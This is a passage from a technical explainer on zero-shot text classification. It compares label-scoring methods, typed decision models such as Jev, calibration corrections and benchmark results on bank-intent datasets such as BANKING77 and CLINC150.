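Relevance is looser than category membership. A help page about lost cards is useful to someone whose card is stuck in a machine, since that customer also needs a new card, so a reranker can correctly give both labels a high score. Search training also usually pairs a short query with a long document, whereas here the query is longer than the document. Rerankers still did better than the other families in Aarab's benchmark.

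### Scoring labels with a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. After a prompt that contains the message, the list of labels and the word "Category:", we can calculate how likely the model is to continue with each label. If label $y$ has tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, its total score is

$$S(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

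and its length-normalised score is $S(y)/n$. First-token scoring uses only the first token at which the labels differ. In each case, a softmax over the labels turns the scores into probabilities. The three rules can disagree about the Lisbon message:

| Label | Token probabilities | Total | Length-normalised | First token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| card swallowed by machine | 0.10, 0.20, 0.90, 0.80 | 35% | 44% | 67% |
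| lost or stolen card | 0.03, 0.35, 0.90, 0.90 | 21% | 39% | 20% |
| exchange rate | 0.02, 0.90 | 44% | 17% | 13% |

The total favours "exchange rate" because it is short, and every extra token multiplies a label's probability by a number below 1. Length normalisation corrects this but favours long labels with predictable endings. Once the model has produced "lost or", the words "stolen card" are nearly certain, so they raise the average regardless of the message.

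First-token scoring has neither problem, but it fails if the bank adds "card not working", which starts with the same token as "card swallowed by machine". Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, handle this with a probability tree. At each point where labels branch, they rescale the probabilities of the permitted tokens to add up to 1, then multiply along the path:

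$$p(y) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_{<i})}{\sum_{c \in C_i} P(c \mid \text{prompt}, t_{<i})}$$

$C_i$ is the set of tokens that continue some label at that point. The branch starting with "card" gets 67%. If the model then gives "swallowed" a probability of 0.20 and "not" 0.05, the two labels in that branch get 53% and 13%.

The choice of scoring rule rarely matters for accuracy. Cook and Song tested eleven open models on five datasets with 3 to 151 labels. With plain-text output, total, length-normalised and tree scoring all averaged 72.3%, excluding the two smallest models. Length-normalised scoring did worse when models had to answer in the JSON data format, averaging 68.1%. Counting only the tokens at which labels branch raised this to 71.5%, which fits the idea that predictable tokens distort the average. Skipping the predictable tokens also saved 88% to 96% of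 the decoding steps on the three largest label sets.

A cheaper option is multiple choice. The prompt lists the labels as A, B and C, and we read off the probability of each letter as the next token. If $h$ is the model's vector at the last position and $w_A$ holds its stored output weights for the letter A, then

$$p(A) = \frac{\exp(w_A \cdot h)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k \cdot h)}$$

This is almost the formula of the bank's old classifier, but $w_A$ belongs to a letter rather than a category. The prompt determines which category A stands for, and that assignment affects the prediction through $h$, so the same stored weights work for any label set. If the three letters scored 4.0, 3.0 and 0.5 for the Lisbon message, their probabilities would be 72%, 26% and 2%.

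Single letters can mark only 26 options, so Li and Wagle number the options instead and have the model complete the phrase "Best answer: [". They score the closing bracket as part of the answer, because "1" alone is also the beginning of "12".

These identifiers can affect accuracy. Cook and Song found that replacing labels with single-token identifiers lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points on average, although their largest Gemma model lost less than half a point. Rastogi and Saravia trained a small model to answer with capital letters, and it scored 76.1% on a reading-comprehension test. Its score fell to 59.3% when they replaced the letters with symbols at test time.

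The last method is to let the model write an answer and search it for a label. This needs no access to token probabilities, but it fails when the reply contains none of the bank's labels, as in "The customer's card was retained". Such failures are uncommon in current models. Cook and Song found a failure rate of 0.22% for the smallest Gemma 4 model and 0.01% for the largest, and average accuracy was about the same as with scoring, 72.4%.

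Scoring has a clearer advantage in confidence. Cook and Song measured AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. Token probabilities reached 0.74 to 0.77, compared with 0.57 to 0.66 for confidence stated in the model's output or estimated from repeated answers. Stated confidence on a five-point verbal scale was better calibrated, meaning it more closely matched how often the model was right. But good calibration alone does not help find errors. A model that is right 72% of the time and always outputs 72% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet its right and wrong answers have the same confidence.

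A language model can also classify more accurately if it writes out its reasoning before choosing a label. Li and Wagle let a 4-billion-parameter model do this, up to a token limit, and its accuracy on JevBench rose from 81.4% to 94.8%.

### Typed decision models

TypeSafe released the first typed decision model, Jev, on 15 September 2026. For the Lisbon message and the bank's three labels, such a model might return probabilities of 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. In the models whose workings are public, each option $i$ gets a score $z_i$, and a softmax with a temperature turns the scores into probabilities, as it can with cosines. A single run of the network, called a forward pass, produces all the scores.

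*Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) collects the little that is public about how Jev gets its scores. According to TypeSafe, Jev is "neither small nor an LLM", has a new architecture and a "parallel sampler", and was trained with a method the company calls Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. TypeSafe has not published the architecture, the training data or the reward. Jev accepts up to 255 options per question. For large label sets, TypeSafe describes a first stage that scores options independently and a second that chooses among them, but none of the papers Tang and Zheng reviewed had tested this.

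Outsiders can still measure how Jev behaves. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) sent Jev 500 examples from each of five datasets, four times each. Its prediction was the same every time for at least 96.4% of examples, but on some datasets its full set of probabilities was the same for fewer than one example in five. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, and it gave the correct option a probability of exactly zero on 0.4% to 7% of test examples, depending on the dataset.

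The open models compute $z_i$ in several ways:

- **LAYA** inserts a marker token for each option into the input of ModernBERT, a transformer encoder, and computes one number from the vector at each marker, as Azizi and colleagues describe. VON is a similar model that receives only the definitions of the options, without their names.
- **Clef**, from Cloudflare, puts the text and all the questions and options into one prompt for a Qwen language model. It averages the final vectors over each option's words and over the question's words. A small additional transformer then lets each option draw on the whole prompt, and the score combines a cosine similarity with the output of a small neural network.
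- **Nimble** adds no new layers. It uses the multiple-choice formula above, with the language model's own weights for the letters, and trains only an adapter, a small set of extra weights inside the model.
- **Decision 1.0 and 2.0** compare the vector at the end of each option with the vector at the end of the prompt. Decision 3.0 returns to answer codes like Nimble's, but also trains the output weights for them.

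Nimble is therefore a language model with some extra training that answers multiple-choice questions. The name "typed decision model" describes what the caller sends and receives more than how the model works.

### Shared words mistaken for shared meaning

Joint models can still be misled by words that appear in both the text and the label. For example, "I haven't lost my card, the machine has it" shares "lost" and "card" with the wrong label. Ma and others questioned the robustness of the entailment approach in *Issues with Entailment-based Zero-shot Text Classification* (2021). Citing that paper, Park and Lee write that entailment classifiers depend heavily on such word patterns and that their performance therefore varies a lot between domains.

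In their own results, the same entailment model's F1 score ranged from 68 on newsgroup topics to 95 on restaurant reviews, with scores of about 80 on news and on Wikipedia topics. A classifier trained on labelled examples scored between 94 and 99 on all four datasets, so the newsgroup posts weren't much harder in themselves. Vague label names could also explain part of the gap, so these scores don't show that shared words caused it.

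To check a particular error, one can replace the word that the message shares with the label and score the message again. If changing "lost" to "mislaid" in "I haven't lost my card, the machine has it" greatly lowers the score for "lost or stolen card", the model was responding to the word "lost".

To address this, Park and Lee trained a second, ordinary classifier on the entailment model's predictions. This raised the newsgroup score to 80 and the Wikipedia score to 92, but barely changed the restaurant review score. The second classifier can learn words that are typical of a category but absent from its name, like "retained" for swallowed cards. Training it takes a large batch of unlabelled texts from the task, which the bank wouldn't have on the first morning.

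Typed decision models have a related weakness with negation. Azizi and colleagues put "Is it false that" in front of yes/no questions, which should reverse the answer. The four typed models they tested returned almost the same probabilities as for the original questions, so VON's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 26.3%. Telling the models to pay attention to the negation didn't help. A small Qwen language model, scored by label probabilities, made the same mistake somewhat less often.

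### Probability split among synonyms

A language model divides its probability among all the words that could come next, including many that aren't labels. Suppose the bank wants to know a customer's mood and the labels are "angry" and "calm". For one message, the model gives "frustrated" 0.35, "annoyed" 0.15, "angry" 0.10 and "calm" 0.15. The words for some form of anger total 60%, but if we compare only the two labels, "calm" gets 60% and "angry" gets 40%.

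Holtzman and others named this effect "surface form competition" in 2021. Tang and Zheng list it among the known biases that typed decision models may inherit. Neither length normalisation nor the probability tree solves it, because both start from the probability of "angry" itself. Entailment models and rerankers avoid it because they score each label without producing its words.

Listing the labels in the prompt should considerably reduce competition between synonyms, because the model can then predict which synonym the answer will use. Answering with letters reduces it further, since "A" has no synonyms. But when Cook and Song listed the permitted labels in their prompts, full labels still did better than single-token identifiers, which suggests that the remaining competition did less harm than the identifiers did.

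A language model can also score each label by how probable the message is given that label. Cook and Song describe a 2024 method, Gen-Z, that does this. The model scores the same words under every label, so a label's length and synonyms don't affect its score as they do when the model predicts the label itself. However, the model has to process the message once per label, so computation grows with the number of labels, as it does with a cross-encoder.

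### Labels that score high whatever the text

A model can be biased toward one label before it has any text to classify. In an experiment by Azizi and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B classified support tickets by choosing between two options, A and B. Half the tickets belonged to each class, but the model picked the same class for 98.6% of them.

Zhao and others proposed a correction called contextual calibration in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021). We run the classifier once on an input without content, such as an empty message, and divide each later probability by the result:

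$$\tilde{p}(y \mid x) \propto \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid \text{empty})}$$

Suppose the bank has only two labels:

| | card swallowed by machine | lost or stolen card |
|---|---|---|
| Empty message | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| "The machine in Lisbon ate my card" | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| After dividing | 0.45 / 0.30 = 1.50 | 0.55 / 0.70 = 0.79 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.66 | 0.34 |

The prediction changes to the right label. The message "Someone took my card on the bus", with raw probabilities of 0.20 and 0.80, becomes 0.37 and 0.63 and keeps its label. With two labels, the correction moves the threshold for "card swallowed by machine" from 0.50 to 0.30.

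This correction assumes an empty message is neutral between the labels. Azizi and colleagues tested it on artificial support tickets with two equally common options, "escalate" and "hold". The rule for choosing between them appeared only in their definitions.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, label probabilities | 78.9% | 86.3% |
| LAYA, typed-decisions version | 74.2% | 78.1% |
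| LAYA, English version | 79.1% | 71.6% |
| VON | 85.2% | 50.0% |

Azizi and colleagues attribute VON's collapse to the definitions, which remain in the empty request and are all that VON uses to tell the options apart. An empty ticket is also not neutral in this test, because it has a correct answer. If the rule is to escalate when an Enterprise customer asks for a refund, the correct answer to an empty ticket is "hold". If the model rightly gives "escalate" a probability of 2% for the empty ticket, the correction will make it escalate every ticket for which that probability is above 2%.

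They recommend applying the correction only to models that respond to the names of the options. This rule would protect VON but not the English version of LAYA, which responds to names and still lost 7.5 points. The correction also lowered the accuracy of both LAYA versions by about 4 points when the options were called A and B, so it is worth testing on a few dozen labelled messages before using it.

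Iqbal and colleagues replaced the empty message with real ones. They averaged a model's predictions over a set of unlabelled texts and called the result its implicit prior, $\pi(y)$. When the mix of categories later changes, for instance because an outage brings in more complaints, they estimate the new shares $q(y)$ by repeating two steps:

$$\tilde{p}(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\,\frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)}, \qquad q(y) \leftarrow \text{average of } \tilde{p}(y \mid x) \text{ over the new texts}$$

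With simulated changes in the mix, this correction brought Jev's stated confidence closer to its actual accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech, the two datasets where its confidence had been least reliable. On the other three, the effect was not statistically significant, and adjusting the probabilities with labelled examples worked much better. Because this kind of correction multiplies Jev's probabilities, it cannot raise the probability of an option to which Jev gave exactly zero.

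### Whether typed decision models improve on ordinary label probabilities

A typed decision model may differ from an ordinary language model in its training and in its readout, which is how it turns internal vectors into option probabilities. The evidence is clearer on the readout.

Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 papers posted between 19 and 24 September 2026, within nine days of Jev's release. Of the 26 papers they could assess on this point, only five included a baseline that used label probabilities from an ordinary language model. None of the five showed evidence that the typed readout by itself improves accuracy. In one, a dedicated typed readout and the language model's ordinary output both had an average accuracy of 0.761. In another, the typed version ranked cases slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.974 against 0.950, but the difference was not statistically significant. Five papers are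 limited evidence, and most of the 28 studied Jev itself, where outsiders can't separate the effect of the readout from that of everything else.

Rastogi and Saravia then ran a controlled comparison, training five readouts on the same 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and the same 15 datasets. All five scored between 81.3% and 82.0% accuracy on the test portions of those datasets. Clef's readout, which adds 27 million parameters, got 81.9%, and plain letter probabilities, which add none, got 81.6%. On five datasets left out of training, letter probabilities came first with 79.4%, but only because the options in one of those datasets were already lettered A to D. Switching to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model added 4 points on the training datasets and 11 on the others. They trained each version only once, so small differences between readouts could be due to chance, but the effect of model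 size is much too large for that.

The effect of decision training varies by task. Iqbal and colleagues compared Nimble-9B with the Qwen model it was built from, using identical prompts and readouts so only the adapter differed. The adapter improved calibration on two sets of customer intents but lowered macro-F1 on financial sentiment by 12 points. Another typed model, Tev1-4B, scored 10 points above its base model on the same sentiment data. That advantage disappeared when they gave the base model a more generic prompt, so the original prompt had lowered the base model's score.

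Li and Wagle found that fine-tuning helps small models most. On 77 banking intents, it raised a 0.6-billion-parameter model from 22.2% to 60.5% and a 4-billion-parameter model from 69.0% to 75.2%. But the training data included those intents, so the fine-tuned models were no longer zero-shot on them. When they trained the larger model on intents alone, its accuracy on JevBench fell by 6.5 points.

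The best evidence for decision training comes from *XDecideBench*, in which Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) compared three open typed models with their Qwen base models on five datasets in twelve languages. The typed models scored higher in every language. On a scale where uniform guessing scores 0 and perfect predictions score 1, Clef got 0.674. Its base model got 0.410 when they scored the full text of each option and 0.584 when they used lettered options, so about two thirds of the apparent gain depended on how they read the base model's answer. The remaining gain is still substantial, but it may come partly from training on similar tasks, which is hard to check because Cloudflare keeps Clef's training data private.

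Jev compares well with untrained open models, but its advantage is small. In Cook and Song's tests, it had an accuracy of 78.8% and an AUROC of 0.801. The largest Gemma 4 model was slightly more accurate, at 80.2%, but had a lower AUROC, meaning its scores were less useful for detecting its errors. No combination of open model and scoring method beat Jev on both measures.

Tang and Zheng conclude that Jev's clearest gains are in speed and cost. Most studies report response times between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds, and several report fees tens to hundreds of times lower than those of the strongest language models. Jev's price advantage is much smaller against small open models. Li and Wagle put the cost of running one with 4 billion parameters at $0.046 per million tokens, while TypeSafe charges $0.042.

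## Testing a classifier on unseen classes, and what current models score

Researchers test an ordinary text classifier by setting aside some texts from every class, training on the rest and counting how many of the set-aside texts it classifies correctly. A bank can learn little from this test about how the classifier will handle categories the bank adds next month, because every class in the test also had training examples. To measure that, the bank has to leave some classes out of training entirely and test the classifier on them.

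### Holding out classes

The bank has labelled messages in 76 categories. To simulate future categories, it could remove all messages in 15 of them from the training data and train on the other 61. It would then test the model on new messages from all 76, offering it all 76 labels for each message.

Measured accuracy on unseen classes can depend heavily on which classes are held out. Yin and colleagues divided the ten topics in their Yahoo! dataset into two halves, trained on one half and tested on all ten, then swapped the halves. One of their baselines compared sums of word vectors and needed no training, so its predictions didn't depend on which half was used for training. It got 43.3% on the half that includes sports and politics, but 28.1% on the half that includes "Society & Culture" and "Family & Relationships". With only one split, a researcher could have reported either number as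 the accuracy on unseen classes. It is better to make several splits and report the average and the spread.

Some held-out classes are also much closer to the training classes than others. If the bank holds out "stolen card" but trains on "lost card", the test is easy. Holding out every card-related class makes the test harder, and more realistic if the bank's next category will come from a new product.

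The bank also has to choose settings, such as the prompt, the number of training steps and any threshold. It can set aside another 15 classes for validation, treat them as unseen while it chooses the settings, and then run the final test once. It shouldn't choose settings using results from the 15 test classes, since it won't have labelled messages for real new categories.

The wording of the labels is a setting too. Suppose the bank tries ten wordings on 616 test messages, and each has a true accuracy of 82%. Chance moves each measured accuracy by about 1.5 points. If these movements were independent, the best of the ten would look about 2.4 points better than it is. The actual bias would be smaller because all ten wordings are tested on the same messages, but it would still grow with the number of wordings tried.

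Real differences between formats can be much larger than this. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, Rafe and Das (2026) gave several typed decision models the same requests. One open model, this-that-model-1.0, scored 86.3% on customer intents when each option had an identifier and a description, and 93.2% when it had only the description. Rafe and Das kept the lower score in their main results because they had fixed the format before seeing any scores.

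They also fixed the rule for reading answers. Qwen3.6-27B, a language model, was supposed to reply with an option's identifier, but in 160 of 600 replies it also copied the description. Its accuracy was 68.3% under the strict rule and 90.7% when they accepted those replies. Reporting both numbers lets readers separate formatting errors from classification errors.

### BANKING77 and CLINC150

BANKING77 is one of two public datasets of customer intents that come up repeatedly in this field. It contains 13,083 messages to an online bank, each labelled with one of 77 intents. Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues (2020) released it in *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* because existing datasets spread their intents over many subjects and so required few fine distinctions between them. They note that some intents partly overlap, such as "reverted top-up" and "failed top-up".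 Single words can also mislead. The message "I found my lost card. Am I still able to use it?" belongs to "link to existing card", not to "card lost".

CLINC150 has 23,700 examples and 150 intents, divided into ten domains of 15 each. It also includes out-of-scope messages, which belong to none of the 150 intents and test whether a system can recognize when no label fits. Its messages average 8 words, compared with 12 in BANKING77.

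CLINC150 has more classes than BANKING77, but most pairs of its classes are far apart in meaning, while all of BANKING77's intents concern one bank. CLINC150's ten domains also make it convenient for the harder kind of split, in which a researcher trains on nine domains and holds out the tenth.

### The pull toward seen classes

When the model can choose between seen and unseen labels, it tends to choose the seen ones too often. Suppose the bank trains a cross-encoder on its old categories. The model learns hundreds of ways customers report a lost card, including "my card is gone" and "I don't have my card any more". For the new label "card swallowed by machine", it can use only the general meanings of the words. The message "the machine took it and now my card is gone" will therefore match patterns that training tied to the old lost-card label. Training also favours the old labels because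 one of them was the right answer to every training message.

Yin and colleagues measured this on their Yahoo! questions, with 130,000 labelled questions for each of the five seen topics. They compared BERT trained directly on pairs of questions and labels with BERT that had first learned entailment from the MNLI dataset:

| Split and model | Seen | Unseen | Plain average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
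| First split, BERT | 72.6 | 44.3 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| First split, BERT with MNLI | 70.9 | 52.1 | 61.5 | 60.1 |
| Second split, BERT | 80.6 | 34.9 | 57.8 | 48.7 |
| Second split, BERT with MNLI | 77.3 | 45.3 | 61.3 | 57.1 |

The gap between seen and unseen classes is large in every row. On the unseen topics of the first split, the untrained word vectors scored 43.3%, and BERT scored one point higher after training on 650,000 labelled questions about other topics. Training BERT on entailment first raised its score on unseen topics much more, but slightly lowered its score on seen topics.

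The last column is calculated from the two accuracies, $s$ for seen and $u$ for unseen classes:

$$H = \frac{2su}{s+u}$$

The harmonic mean, like the F1 score, stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A classifier that gets 85% on seen classes and never predicts an unseen one has a plain average of 42.5% but a harmonic mean of zero. In the table, the two BERT rows without MNLI have almost the same plain average, although one is over 9 points worse on unseen topics. Their harmonic means differ by more than 6 points. But a bank that adds a category only once a year should give $s$ more weight than $H$ does.

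The usual correction subtracts a constant $\gamma$ from the score of every seen label before choosing the highest:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \left[F(x,y) - \gamma \cdot \mathbb{1}(y \in S)\right]$$

The term $\mathbb{1}(y \in S)$ is 1 for seen labels and 0 for unseen ones. Suppose "The machine in Lisbon ate my card" scores 0.62 for the seen label "lost or stolen card" and 0.59 for the unseen label "card swallowed by machine". With $\gamma = 0.05$, the seen label drops to 0.57 and the unseen one correctly wins. But "My card never came back from the restaurant", which scores 0.55 and 0.52 for the same two labels, also switches to the unseen label, and in this case the seen label was right. Raising $\gamma$ trades accuracy on seen classes for accuracy on unseen ones. Plotting the two accuracies against each other for many values of $\gamma$ shows the whole trade-off without the need to pick one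 value.

Yin and colleagues' margin of 0.05 is a version of this rule. They tuned it on a development set with 6,000 labelled questions for each of the ten topics, including the unseen ones. Although the margin is only one number, it controls the balance between seen and unseen classes, and the bank would have no labelled questions for a new category. Tuning the margin on separate validation classes would have avoided this problem.

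The plain BERT baseline in the table used no margin and took the label with the highest probability, so some of the gain on unseen topics could come from the margin instead of from MNLI. The version that learned entailment from RTE appears to have used the same margin, but it gained only 1.0 point on the first split and 5.7 on the second, compared with 7.8 and 10.4 with MNLI. The margin therefore probably accounts for a minor part of the gain.

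### How unseen the classes are

A class absent from a model's training data can still resemble the classes it was trained on. In their test without any task data, Yin and colleagues included a BERT model trained on 100,000 Wikipedia articles and their categories. This model met the definition of zero-shot, although it had already been trained to sort texts by topic. It scored 52.1% on the Yahoo! topics, compared with 45.7% for their best combination of entailment models, and they attribute this lead to the similarity between Wikipedia's categories and Yahoo!'s. It scored 4 points lower than that combination on emotions and 10 points lower on the needs of people in a disaster.

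In *Label Agnostic Pre-training for Zero-shot Text Classification*, Clarke, Heng and colleagues (2023) trained several models on nine datasets and tested them on nine others, three each for sentiment, intent and topic. They report a "high correlation" between accuracy on the new datasets and the share of label words that also occurred in training labels, but they don't give a coefficient.

Their scores fit the claim. Overlap generally fell from sentiment to intent to topic, and a BERT cross-encoder averaged 69.4% on the new sentiment datasets, 68.6% on intents and 21.5% on topics. The number of classes doesn't explain the drop, because the model got 51.4% on BANKING77, with its 77 intents, but only 13.6% on patents with nine topics, where guessing gives 11%. BERT trained on labelled examples reached 94.8% on European Union laws, where the zero-shot model got 28.7%, so at least some of the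 topic texts can be classified accurately.

The topic datasets consisted of patents, laws and financial complaints, which differ from the training texts in both style and labels. With only three datasets of each kind, label-word overlap could simply reflect general similarity to the training data. Clarke and colleagues also raised the average on the new topic datasets from 21.5% to 31.4% by first training the model to recognise whether a text came from a sentiment, intent or topic dataset. This did not change the label-word overlap, so overlap is not the only factor affecting the scores.

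That study's training datasets included CLINC150, which shares the intent "exchange rate" with BANKING77. Before calling a class unseen, a researcher should at least compare the two lists of labels, including synonyms.

Testing on unseen classes is harder with language models, because their pretraining text may be contaminated with the test texts and their gold labels, the test texts alone, other labelled texts from the same dataset, or only the annotators' instructions. Evaluators can search public training data for copies, but if the data are secret, nobody outside the company that trained the model can rule out contamination. A model that fails to reproduce a dataset when prompted may still have learned from it.

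A search for test items copied into the training data can find every copy and still miss the most useful kind of exposure, which is training on other examples from the same dataset. Rafe and Das tested typed models on social media posts labelled with one of six emotions, using the writer's hashtag as the gold label. Two open models scored about 80% and Jev scored 50.4%. One of the open models, decider-2b, had been trained on the training portion of the same dataset, and the other was adapted from decider-2b. After the 30 test posts whose text occurred in that training portion were removed, decider-2b still scored 80.3%, so its score didn't come from memorised answers.

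Rafe and Das then repeated the comparison on Reddit comments from GoEmotions, a dataset labelled by human raters. The 30-point lead shrank to about 1 point, which was not statistically significant. The two models had learned the first dataset's labelling conventions rather than how to recognise emotions in general. An evaluator who had only deleted duplicate texts would have missed this.

Training on a dataset doesn't always help so much. Kev-9B was trained on BANKING77 and scored 84.9% on it, against 82.1% for Jev, again not a significant difference. Jev's training data are secret, so it may have been trained on BANKING77 too.

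The best way to prevent models from having seen a test in training is to keep it unpublished. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) compares ten systems on 14 test sets in English and South Slavic languages, most of which are kept off the web and available on request. GPT-5 and GPT-4o, given no examples, had average ranks of 2.29 and 2.36, ahead of classifiers trained for each task, which averaged 3.21. Models can therefore score well zero-shot on texts they are unlikely to have seen.

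The trained classifiers beat most of the language models on topics and web genres, where the test sets are private. The language models did best relative to the trained classifiers on sentiment, the only task with public test sets. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues suggest that sentiment is a broad enough concept for a strong model to classify without training. That is plausible, and zero-shot models do well on sentiment elsewhere too, but the same pattern would appear if the language models had seen the public test sets during training.

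### BTZSC: 38 models on 22 datasets

The widest comparison of different kinds of model is BTZSC by Aarab. It has 22 English datasets: eleven for topic, six for sentiment, three for intent and two for emotion. Average text length ranges from 8 tokens for voice assistant commands to 293 for film reviews. Thirteen datasets have only two classes, and BANKING77 has the most, with 77.

Every model got the same label descriptions, such as "The overall sentiment within the Amazon product review is positive", which Aarab took from earlier work and didn't adjust for any model. Each kind of model scored the descriptions in its usual way, and the language models used the multiple-choice format. The overall score is the plain average of the macro-F1 scores on the 22 datasets. These are the best models of each kind:

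| Model | Topic | Sentiment | Intent | Emotion | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker: Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Language model: Mistral-Nemo, 12B | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Embedding model: GTE-large | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Entailment model: DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Encoder without such training: BERT-large | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

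The last row shows that pretraining alone isn't enough. BERT-large was pretrained on a great deal of text, but it wasn't trained to place a text's vector close to the vector of a description of that text.

Sentiment is the easiest task by far. It usually has only two labels, and reviewers tend to use words like those in the labels. Emotion is the hardest, and no model scored above 0.51. One of its two datasets has 32 emotions, many of which must be hard even for people to tell apart. "Topic" is a mixed group that includes detecting insults and threats on Wikipedia and checking whether a summary is faithful to its article.

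Half the datasets test topic classification, so topics make up half the overall score, which favours the language models. If each of the four tasks counted equally, Mistral-Nemo and GTE-large would tie at 0.59. For a bank that sorts messages by intent, GTE-large is the better choice, because it scores 0.59 on intent while Mistral-Nemo scores 0.46, and it is a much smaller model. Aarab found that most of the models with an above-average combination of speed and accuracy were embedding models.

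The ranking largely holds on other datasets. When Aarab repeated the evaluation on eight classification tasks from MTEB, a benchmark for embedding models, the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.69, meaning that roughly 85% of model pairs were in the same order both times.

Size helped some kinds of model much more than others. Going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised the Qwen3 reranker's score from 0.61 to 0.72, but the Qwen3 embedding model's only from 0.58 to 0.59. The language model Qwen3-8B scored 0.66. Three models of the same size and origin therefore differed by up to 13 points, depending on their training and how they scored labels. The embedding model probably gains little from size because it still represents each text with a single vector.

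Among language models, Gemma 3 scored 0.28 with 270 million parameters and 0.36 with 1 billion. At 3 to 4 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 and Phi-4-mini both scored 0.43 and Qwen3-4B scored 0.65, so training mattered more than size in that range. Large entailment models scored 3.5 points higher on average than their smaller versions. Training on five entailment datasets instead of one or two raised scores by more, about 6 points.

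Aarab also checked whether models that score higher on entailment are better at classification. For entailment models, the relationship was nearly linear, and stronger language models were generally better at both tasks. The relationship was this close partly because Aarab trained most of the entailment models on the same five datasets used to test entailment. Rerankers followed the same trend more loosely, and several classified well despite mediocre entailment scores. Embedding models all had similar entailment scores but very different classification scores, so an entailment test doesn't help in choosing between them.

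### Newer and larger models

Aarab left out models above 12 billion parameters because the benchmark is about fast and cheap classification. Later tests fill part of the gap. Rafe and Das ran current models on 600 messages from CLINC150 and 616 from BANKING77, each with the full list of intents:

| Model | CLINC150 accuracy | BANKING77 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa entailment model, zero-shot | 50.7% | 68.3% |
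| Qwen3-14B | 72.8% | 65.9% |
| Jev | 91.3% | 82.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, with written reasoning | 92.8% | 82.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.2% | 82.1% |
| DeBERTa trained on the dataset's own labels | 95.3% | 95.0% |

On CLINC150, Gemma 4's score is not statistically different from that of a classifier trained on labelled examples of all 150 intents. For broad, clearly separated intents like these, training examples now make almost no difference. On BANKING77, the same model scores 13 points below a trained classifier.

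Jev, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 come from three different developers but score within half a point of each other on BANKING77. This suggests that the dataset limits their scores more than the models do, although similar scores don't prove that they make the same errors. Random mistakes in the gold labels can't explain most of their shortfall, since the trained classifier agrees with 95% of those labels. More likely, the classifier learned from its training examples how the annotators separated similar intents. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) has evidence on this question from 46 published test sets.

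Increasing model size beyond 12 billion parameters seems to raise scores less than increasing it up to that point. In *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B averaged 76.8% across seven sets of classification and reasoning questions, Gemma 4 12B averaged 87.8% and Gemma 4 31B averaged 88.4%. The larger Gemma model led by about 4 points in another of the paper's comparisons, so extra size can still help.

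Small models fall furthest behind when there are many labels or the question requires reasoning. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) compared Jev with Gemma-4-E4B, a small model, on 37 datasets, and Jev scored higher on all of them. The gap was only 1 to 2 points on sentiment and language identification, while CLINC150 was among the datasets with the widest gaps. Against Qwen3.8-27B, Jev was ahead on 27 datasets and behind on 9, mostly by small amounts.

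OpenAI's GPT-6 models do about as well as these. In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 25 systems on questions with fixed options from 36 datasets. Without reasoning, GPT-6 Luna scored 80.9% and GPT-6 Sol 79.9%, compared with 78.4% for Jev. Many of those questions test knowledge of medicine, law or mathematics, so the average is a poor measure of how well the models classify text.

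Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to the bank's problem in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*. The models assigned one of four emotions to posts and comments from ten datasets in five languages. The researchers averaged each model's scores over four wordings of the question, without using labelled data to choose between them. GPT-6 Luna, Jev and OpenAI's decision service, which runs on GPT-6 Luna, all had a macro-F1 of about 0.71. An encoder trained separately on each dataset reached 0.717. These scores are much higher than the emotion scores in BTZSC, but four emotions are much easier to separate than 32.

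The near-tie averages large differences in both directions. The three zero-shot systems scored 13 to 16 points above the trained encoder on a German dataset with 1,388 training texts, and 17 to 22 points below it on GoEmotions, which has 24,802 training texts. When Piccolo and colleagues trained the encoder on one emotion dataset and tested it on another, its average fell to 0.553, about 15 points below the zero-shot systems. A bank that trains a classifier on another bank's labelled messages may therefore do worse than one that uses no labelled messages.

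A model with a good average score can also fail almost completely on one class. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash sorted descriptions of attacks by type without examples. Its F1 score on bombings was 0.95, as good as the trained classifiers' scores. On the class "Unknown" it scored 0.07, while the trained classifiers reached 0.61 and 0.65. A model can infer what to look for from the word "bombing", but the label "Unknown" doesn't specify how little information a description had to contain before the human coders gave up on naming the type.

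## Choosing label names and definitions

A caller can describe a new class with a short name, such as "billing", and a longer definition, such as "invoices, payments and refunds". The definition can state any rule that the name leaves out, but in several current models it has little effect when the name already has its own meaning.

### Names against definitions

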